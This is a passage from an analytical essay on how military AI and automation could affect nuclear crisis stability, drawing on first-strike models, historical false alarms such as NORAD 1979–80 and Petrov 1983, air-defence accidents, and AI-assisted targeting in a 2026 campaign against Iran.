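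He also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war has gone badly and time is short, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because sharing them increases the danger of inadvertent escalation that Posen described.

Fast decisions are hard to avoid when drones fight drones, but a government only has to rush a decision to launch nuclear weapons if waiting would mean losing them. This was already the standard view in 1960, when the magazine introduction to Schelling's essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever the warning lights flash. A government with such forces can take time to decide, so the effect of speed depends a great deal on whether AI makes nuclear forces easier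 to destroy.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive by hiding. Satellites, drones and underwater sensors produce far more data than analysts can examine, and machine learning might use it to find the hidden weapons. If so, a country that struck first would suffer less retaliation, and the threshold for striking first would fall from 40% towards 20%.

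A recent formal model approaches this from the side of the attacker. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the destruction that retaliation would cause, and I is the cost of acting. An attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose I = 1 and D = 100 (again, invented numbers). If a first strike has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 910. The threshold falls to 102 at a 50% chance and about 12 at 90%. Unlike the fear model, this model covers attack for gain, but it assumes that a state that waits is safe, so fear has no role in it. The paper uses the nuclear standoff mainly as a contrast to a race for artificial general intelligence, in which it assumes that the loser could not retaliate.

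The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI will make them much easier to destroy. They object that Lieber and Press assume the attacker's sensors keep working and the defender does little to interfere with them. They also point out that an attacker who finds a missile launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher may fire or move before the weapon arrives.

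The attacker also has to destroy every launcher, or nearly every one, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. If a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8%. Even at 99% each, it is about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one launcher survives.

Submarines are even harder to target. The hunter has to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, locate it precisely and track it until a weapon gets close enough, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and small batteries. They can send little data through water, and the surface relays that would help them are easy to jam. Searching in narrow straits would take fewer sensors, but of the nuclear powers only China and Britain have submarines that must pass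 through such straits to reach their main targets, and China can also cover those targets with land-based missiles. A disarming strike would also have to succeed against the whole fleet at almost the same moment.

This analysis dates from 2019, before most of the recent progress in AI, but many of the obstacles are physical. Better software only partly helps with battery life or the time a torpedo takes to arrive. Horowitz makes a similar argument in 2026, but warns that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies improved faster than most experts expect.

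A state can fear a capability that its rival doesn't have. Horowitz and colleagues, whose discussion of tracking draws on a 2018 RAND report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, warn that leaders who believe their deterrent is vulnerable may put forces on higher alert or delegate authority to launch, even if the belief is wrong. Altmann and Sauer add that drone swarms could attack the exposed parts of a nuclear force, such as antennas, sensors and air intakes. Even if an attacker had little confidence in such a plan, its possibility would make both sides more nervous. Altmann and Sauer also think swarms would make surprise attacks more tempting in general, because swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, and put no soldiers at risk.

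A state can restore confidence in its ability to retaliate by building more missiles. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, noted that concern about surprise attack can be a reason to allow more missiles rather than fewer, because deterrence depends on how many would survive the enemy's first strike. If a state wants ten missiles to survive on average, and each has a 10% chance, it needs 100. If better tracking cuts the chance to 5%, it needs 200. The extra missiles might make a crisis calmer, but the rival would probably respond by building more of its own.

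### Not knowing what the rival's machines will do

A government estimates the risk of attack partly by studying how its rival's officers train, what doctrine they follow, and how they behaved in earlier crises. New software may have no such history, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour.

Suppose a government knows that its rival has automated part of its forces but can't tell how. The chance that the rival will attack is 5% if its software is cautious and 60% if the software reacts to slight provocation. If both seem equally likely, the average is 32.5%, low enough that the government should wait. But military planners often prepare for the worst case, and at 60% they would strike first. Opacity is therefore most dangerous between states that already assume the worst about each other, and Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to bring back worst-case thinking between Russia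 and NATO.

States may also misjudge how sensitive their rivals' warning systems are. Citing the researcher Lora Saalman, Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, whereas Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt their early warning would detect a fast, stealthy one. Two governments with these priorities would tune the same program differently. An American analyst who assumed a Chinese system worked like an American one could badly underestimate how easily it raises an alarm.

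More information wouldn't always make a state's intentions clear. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to respond to a strike it expects. Software that detects such preparations sooner could cause alarm earlier without showing which kind they are.

Opacity can also restrain an attacker. A state with weak conventional forces might automate part of its nuclear command so that nobody, including its own leaders, knows exactly what would trigger a launch. Horowitz and colleagues think a government willing to take the risk could use this uncertainty to limit an enemy's attacks. The enemy might keep well away from anything that could trigger a launch, but it might also trigger one by mistake.

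### Automated retaliation

A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schelling devoted a chapter of the same book to one solution, "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both, and the other may give in. A government can put similar pressure on an opponent by raising the risk of a war it would never deliberately choose.

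Automation could make such threats more credible, because a computer would launch even when launching was irrational, unless somebody had programmed it not to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. But the comparison combines a commitment to retaliate with a threat that leaves something to chance. A perfectly reliable machine would provide only the commitment, because it would fire if and only if an attack came. If the machine might misread its sensors, a great deal would be left to chance, including whether it fired when nobody had attacked. Any real system would probably combine commitment with some risk of error.

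In the first-strike model, a reliable automated retaliation system appears to improve stability. If retaliation is certain and the rival knows it, the rival's loss from striking first might be 9 instead of 4, which raises its threshold for striking to 90%. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin reasoned roughly this way in 2019, when they argued that the United States may need an automated response system because new weapons leave so little time to react.

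The model doesn't include the risk that an unreliable machine will launch by mistake. A rival that worried about a false launch couldn't protect itself by attacking, because the attack would set off the machine. So the machine could make a war caused by reciprocal fear less likely and an accidental war more likely, and a calculation based only on the choice to strike or wait can't show which effect is larger.

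A threat of automated retaliation also has to be visible to the enemy to deter it, and Horowitz and colleagues stress that a state can't easily prove what its software will do. If a state automates its retaliation but can't convince its enemy that it has, it gives up flexibility without gaining deterrence.

By that standard, the Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter made no sense. But former Soviet officers said the system was meant to influence their own leaders, who would not need to launch on an ambiguous warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. On this account, automation gave leaders more time to decide, whereas people usually fear it will give them less.

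Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, and the share strongly opposed to defying Russia from 10.9% to 20%. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, with milder wording, the automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

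The 117 Members of Parliament surveyed thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, at just under 40%, yet they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which removes the problem of proof that Horowitz and colleagues consider so serious. The threat also protected an invasion, so if automation does make threats more credible, aggressors can use it as well as defenders.

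Horowitz doubts that many governments will want such a machine, because leaders generally try to keep control over escalation and avoid limiting their own options. He sees a possible exception in autocracies, where rulers often distrust their officers and may like depending on fewer of them.

### How AI could make crises safer

All of these mechanisms can also work in reverse and make a crisis more stable. In the decision-time example, a government needed ten minutes of checking to learn that an attack was only 5% likely. If software did the same checks in two minutes, even a government with very little time would get the answer before it had to act. Horowitz similarly argues that the sooner a system recognises a launch, the longer leaders have to think about it. This benefit lasts only if governments don't use up the extra minutes by adopting plans that require a faster response.

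Better warning would also help before any alarm. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to help analysts search large amounts of data for unusual military activity. Such searches could make surprise attacks harder to prepare, and finding nothing unusual could reassure leaders that no attack is coming. In the model, this lowers p for both sides, and because each side's fear increases the other's, a little reassurance could have a large effect.

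The main difficulty is a lack of real data, because no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack. Developers would have to train a system on simulations instead. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that machine learning could at best show that some behaviour was outside the norm, and could not reliably judge that an attack was imminent. They add that people may trust a system too much in a crisis because it worked well in peacetime.

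Design can reduce this problem. Soviet early-warning software once displayed "missile strike" when its satellites had detected only flashes. If the screen had shown "flashes" instead, the operators would have been more aware of how little they knew. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that people then need time to interpret the data themselves.

The argument from communications is stronger, because it doesn't require a machine to judge anyone's intentions. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces has a reason to launch early or delegate authority. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-endurance drones could replace destroyed satellites, and that networks could repair themselves after jamming or physical attack. If leaders trust that their orders will get through even after a first strike, suffering one becomes less disastrous, which moves the threshold towards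 80%. Schwartz and Horowitz also mention proposals to use AI to search a country's own nuclear command systems for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

Uncrewed bombers could also help forces survive a surprise attack, because they can stay in the air longer, where they are harder to destroy than at their bases. Crews of the American B-2 have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80 hours when Horowitz and colleagues wrote. But nobody on board could intervene if something went wrong. An American surveillance drone came down in Iran in 2011, and losing a nuclear-armed aircraft that way would be much worse.

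Slow weapons can also be a problem if they can't be recalled. Russia's planned Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would need more than two days to travel from the Barents Sea to New York at its reported top speed. Russia and the United States might agree to stop fighting while it was still on its way.

The net effect depends on what states choose to adopt. Horowitz thinks that choice depends mainly on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has little reason to accept unreliable automation. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits the same pattern. This is plausible, but Horowitz says there isn't yet the evidence to test it. If he is right, the states most drawn to risky automation may also be among those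 least able to pay for careful testing.

Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first trust the technology too much (automation bias), then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Most of the stabilising benefits would come in the last stage, so a technology that eventually makes crises safer could make them more dangerous first.

### Pressure to field systems early

The danger of the early period depends partly on how quickly militaries put unfinished systems into service. Altmann and Sauer expect them to hurry, because a military that gains a lead can't expect to keep it for long and so has a reason to exploit it quickly. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, much of the technology comes from civilian industry, and software is easy to copy or steal. The laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for instance, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars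 by 2017. The number of countries developing armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and a country that can build a remotely controlled drone can probably give it some autonomy.

In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

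The choice to field a military AI system before testing is finished has the same structure as the choice to strike in the first-strike model. Each military would prefer that both finish testing. But if one thinks the other is likely enough to field early, it does better by fielding early too, which then confirms the other's suspicions. Secrecy makes this worse, because neither side can see how thoroughly the other is testing.

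Horowitz's main reply is that militaries want systems that work, and a system with serious safety flaws doesn't. He notes that the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. He also argues that the risk is greatest if AI improves at a moderate pace, because systems may then be impressive enough to deploy but still have serious flaws. If AI improves very quickly, the systems may be reliable by the time militaries field them, and if it improves very slowly, militaries won't think they are ready.

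His reply is most convincing for nuclear launch systems, where an error would be catastrophic and the officers in charge are known to be cautious. It is weaker for drones and decision support software, which militaries can introduce with much less scrutiny. In a crisis, these systems could still produce a false report or an unplanned shot that makes a nuclear-armed rival fear an attack.

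## What past accidents with automated military systems show

Automated military systems produced false reports and unplanned shots long before they used machine learning. The best documented false reports came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters. In 1979 and 1980, its computers sent other commands several false warnings of incoming Soviet missiles.

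### NORAD in 1979 and 1980

American satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, calls this use of two different physical signals a critical feature of the design. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. All three also received some of the satellite and radar data directly.

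Officers assessed a warning in up to three conference calls. Duty officers held the first, more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined the second, and the president would have joined the third. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine first calls and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents led to a second call, and none led to a third.

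Real objects caused two of the four alarms. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine's missile, and the White House aide Colonel William Odom got a call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and one appeared to be on a path that could reach North America. The other two alarms came from NORAD's computers.

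On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data from a software test got into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passes on the memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. They judged the attack false in under six minutes. By the time the incident was over, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

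Six minutes was fast, but it may still have been too slow. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. Gates wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

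The accounts conflict on some important points. The Archive dates Brzezinski's call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. Kimball also writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert in November, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had better information, but he also had a reason to be reassuring, and his memo ends with points to stress to Congress, the press and allies.

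Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, later wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence detected the American alert as it happened or Soviet leaders only read about it in the newspapers. If they only read about it, they couldn't have reacted in time to make things worse.

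A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the June 1980 alarms. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they stayed normal, and nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts were seeing.

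Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs what happened on 3 June:

- At 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
- At 2:27 SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. By one account, it had already telephoned NORAD and heard that there were no launches.
- At 2:28 NORAD gave the all-clear, and SAC's crews soon shut down their engines but stayed on board.
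- At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.
- At 2:39 the Pentagon's duty officer opened a conference call, and at 2:49 he raised it to the more senior level, although every post had concluded that the data were false.
- At 2:51 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, because a call at that level triggered the launch automatically.
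- At 2:58 SAC ended its alert.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack warning reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had evaluated the false data correctly and done nothing irrevocable. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, was more concerned. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the false warnings as nearly causing an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO officials testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

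The senators are right that starting an engine is far from dropping a bomb, but their judgement covers only the American side of the problem. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. According to the National Security Archive, a Pentagon official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

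Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, and they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers, because their checklists covered how to respond to an attack but not how to handle a display they didn't trust. This criticism is a little harsh on the officers of 3 June, who doubted the data within minutes. It is fairer for 6 June, when SAC sounded the same alarm even though everybody knew the system had been producing false messages.

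### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm came at a much worse time. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). By 1983 he led the country. On 1 September that year, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people.

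Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new and he didn't trust it, and that radar had not confirmed an attack. Investigators eventually attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

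Washington didn't know about the false alarm, so there was no American reaction to misread. Petrov probably gets too much credit in the popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He didn't control any missiles, and his superiors would also have wanted confirmation from radar. His reasoning also had a weakness, because Soviet leaders feared a small, sudden strike on their command posts, and the first minutes of such a strike might have looked much like what he saw. But he did consider whether a government would launch the kind of attack being reported, which the warning system couldn't do.

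### How much to believe an alarm

As with the patrol vessel's classifier, how far to believe an alarm depends on how rare real attacks are. Let *a* be the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm that day. If the system detects 99% of real attacks, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.99*a* / (0.99*a* + *f*).

Suppose the daily chance of attack is one in a million and the system gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. All the numbers here are invented. In a million days there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so about 0.1% of alarms would be real. The table adds a system with 100 times fewer false alarms, and a crisis in which the daily chance of attack rises to one in a thousand.

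| Chance that an alarm is real | One false alarm per 1,000 days | One false alarm per 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: daily chance of attack 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Crisis: daily chance of attack 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

The equipment is the same in both rows, but an alarm from the better system is probably false in calm times and almost certainly real in a crisis, because political conditions have made an attack more likely. No sensor measures the chance that a rival government will attack today, so officials have to estimate it. If they believe the chance is one in a thousand when it is still one in a million, they will treat an alarm as 99% likely to be real when it is 91% likely to be false.

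A second sensor helps, but less in a crisis. Suppose a radar confirms 99% of real attacks and also, by coincidence, 1% of the satellites' false alarms. If the better satellite system gives an alarm in calm times and the radar shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls from 9% to about 0.1%. In a crisis it falls only from 99% to 50%, which is still above the 40% at which a government in the earlier first-strike model would attack. This calculation assumes that the radar has had time to detect the missiles, but it may not have in the first minutes of an attack.

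People handled the known false alarms well, but they might not do so in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. The National Security Archive describes relations at the time as already difficult, but no military confrontation was under way. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been more nervous, and might have launched bombers, if a false alarm had coincided with a crisis or with Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launches of March 1980 came only 11 weeks before the chip failed.

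Frequent false alarms are also dangerous because people may stop taking alarms seriously. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to Carter about the June incidents, Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real alarm "to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system.

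AI could reduce the number of false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile, and suggests that AI could also spot faulty sensors. In the table, this would move a country from the left column to the right. During a 30-day crisis, the chance of a false alarm would fall from about 3% to 0.03%. The remaining false alarms would be more convincing, but leaders would have to become about 100 times more likely to act on a false alarm to cancel out the benefit. Better software therefore looks like an improvement, as long as governments don't respond by cutting back their checks. They might be tempted to, because if a system gave a false alarm once in 270 years, probably no serving officer would ever have seen it be wrong.

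### Shots that people regretted

Early warning leaves people at least a few minutes between an alarm and an irreversible act. Air defence often leaves less.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. He got no answer to radio warnings and fired about seven minutes after the plane took off.

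The software's output was accurate, but the captain received wrong information. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had probably distorted the data without realising it because they expected an attack. The design gave them little help, since the large screens in the control room didn't show altitude and somebody had to compare successive figures on a small display to work out whether the plane was climbing.

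Iran's leaders did not believe that such an advanced ship could make that mistake, and called the shooting deliberate. They had few means of retaliating after eight years of war with Iraq, and about two weeks later they accepted a UN ceasefire. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade them, because they took it as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war fully on Iraq's side. If so, they mistook an accident for a deliberate act, as escalation theorists fear, but the mistake helped persuade them to stop fighting.

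The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were closer to a failure of the machine. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and trusted the classification. About ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" without meaning them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

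The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. It also pointed out that real threats were rare, a problem that affects early warning too. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so even a very small chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft made a fatal mistake likely eventually. The shootdowns didn't escalate the war, because the victims' governments were allies who could ask what had happened and believe the answer. But a system's error could provoke fire even from its own side. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and hit it.

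On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile from its north into Pakistan, a rival state. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile landed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan tracked it and announced the incident the next day. India waited until 11 March to say publicly that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch. That August it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures, which suggests that human error also contributed.

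Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. Restraint was fairly easy for Pakistan because a single unarmed missile had hit nothing important during a quiet period. The same radar track would have looked far more like an attack in February 2019, when the two air forces were bombing each other's territory and Pakistan's radar operators had more reason to expect one.

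### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means one step quickly follows another, leaving little time to intervene. Like Spazian and colleagues, Perrow thought extra safeguards could backfire by making a system more complex.

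Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which constantly do dangerous work but rarely have disasters. They credited backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let junior people stop an operation. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory. Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and mostly agreed with Perrow.

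NORAD's record contains some evidence for both sides. Independent sensors showed that the attack warnings were false, as high-reliability theory would predict. But the June alarms came from a message that NORAD sent to check that its lines were working, so a feature meant to reveal failures created a new one, as Perrow warned could happen.

The record on learning from these accidents is also mixed. After the November 1979 accident, the Air Force built a separate test site, and NORAD launched no fighters during the false alarms of June 1980. But NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November accident and was told there was no money. After the false alarm on 3 June, it added a program to catch the error, but the program failed to catch it on 6 June. Sagan criticizes officials for blaming a chip or a wrong tape when the problem was how they had designed and run the whole system.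 The chip cost 46 cents, but GAO put the eventual cost of the fix, the test procedures and the test facility at over $16 million.

GAO considered the test-data and chip failures preventable, but expected sensors to keep mistaking harmless objects for launches because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. Good management can probably eliminate particular faults, but not all false alarms.

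High-reliability theory also depends on crews getting regular practice. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft every day and quickly learns from its mistakes, whereas no early-warning crew has ever seen a real nuclear attack. The theory is therefore more promising for drones in daily use than for nuclear warning. But if drones fought faster than people could follow, it would be less promising for them too, because automation would tighten the coupling that Perrow worried about.

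### How far these cases apply to AI

Only a handful of these incidents are publicly known, and most of what we know about them is what governments chose to release. NORAD kept no records of false computer messages before June 1980, and could only estimate that there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of another false alarm, on 28 May 1980, for decades. The Soviet public did not hear about Petrov until the 1990s, and other nuclear powers may have had alarms that nobody has disclosed. The record also has a survivorship bias, since an accident that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to investigate it. We know that no false alarm has started a nuclear war so far, but we can't tell from this record how much of that was luck.

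Human control had mixed results in these cases. People caught the errors at NORAD and in the Soviet bunker, made the error themselves on the *Vincennes*, and accepted the software's error when a Patriot fired at the Tornado. They did best when they had a separate source of information and could take a precaution without committing themselves to a more dangerous step.

None of these systems used modern machine learning. Their software mostly followed fixed rules, and investigators could usually trace a fault to a component or a procedure, although NORAD could not reproduce exactly how test data had entered the live warning system in November 1979. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that machines, unlike human commanders, can't follow a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Today's language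 models handle broad instructions much better than the systems of 2021 did, so the contrast with human commanders is weaker now, but a model that can interpret an instruction may still show poor judgement in a crisis.

The more lasting difference may be that errors become harder to recognise. In June 1980, officers recognised the reported attack as false partly because the numbers kept changing, the command posts saw different attacks, and 220 missiles had supposedly landed without anyone noticing an explosion. A modern system that combines all the sensor data into one assessment could send every post the same wrong but plausible picture, with no such discrepancies to make officers suspicious.

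## What AI in current operations has and has not shown

The US military already merges its data into a single picture like this, but it does so to choose targets rather than to warn of nuclear attack. It used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, throughout its air and missile campaign against Iran, which ran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire in April.

### Targeting in Iran

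Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also worked out which American unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested a line of attack and the munitions to use. Commanders could then act on the plan by clicking on the same screen. Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Commanders can use it to request lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of a strike. Defense One (2026) points out that Claude was one part of a larger system, although some press reports gave the impression that it ran the targeting.

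Software therefore did much of the finding and ranking of targets, while people formally decided what to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversaw the campaign, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He did not name the systems or say how long anyone spent checking a target. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, about 13 of those strikes would have been mistaken.

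One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian military compound. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

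In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a September Bloomberg report in which officials described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The officials said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff working on civilian protection. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

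These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both start from a record that people had failed to update, and neither describes a malfunction. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, which a properly working system might well do if its database listed the school as a military facility. The September account adds that people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, since the staff apparently relied on Maven for a check that its maker says wasn't its job.

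It is less clear that AI made the mistake more likely. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. Militaries evidently make such errors without Maven. More automation might even have prevented this one, because a program that compared the target list with public maps could have flagged the school for a human to check. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

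Nobody has publicly traced any escalation to the Minab strike. But any such escalation would be hard to detect, because the strike came on the first day of a war that the United States had deliberately opened with more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. Iran launched over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war, and it had ample reason to do so even without Minab.

Iranian officials did not treat the strike as an honest mistake, and neither had their predecessors when the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* quotes an Iranian embassy's demand that "the commanders and perpetrators must be held accountable". According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, China's state security minister cited AI-directed strikes on Iran as evidence that AI now plays a key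 role in war. Cooper, however, had described people directing the strikes with help from AI. If Chinese leaders believe American software has more authority than it does, they may misread the intentions behind an American strike.

### Ukraine and Gaza

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last stretch on its own.

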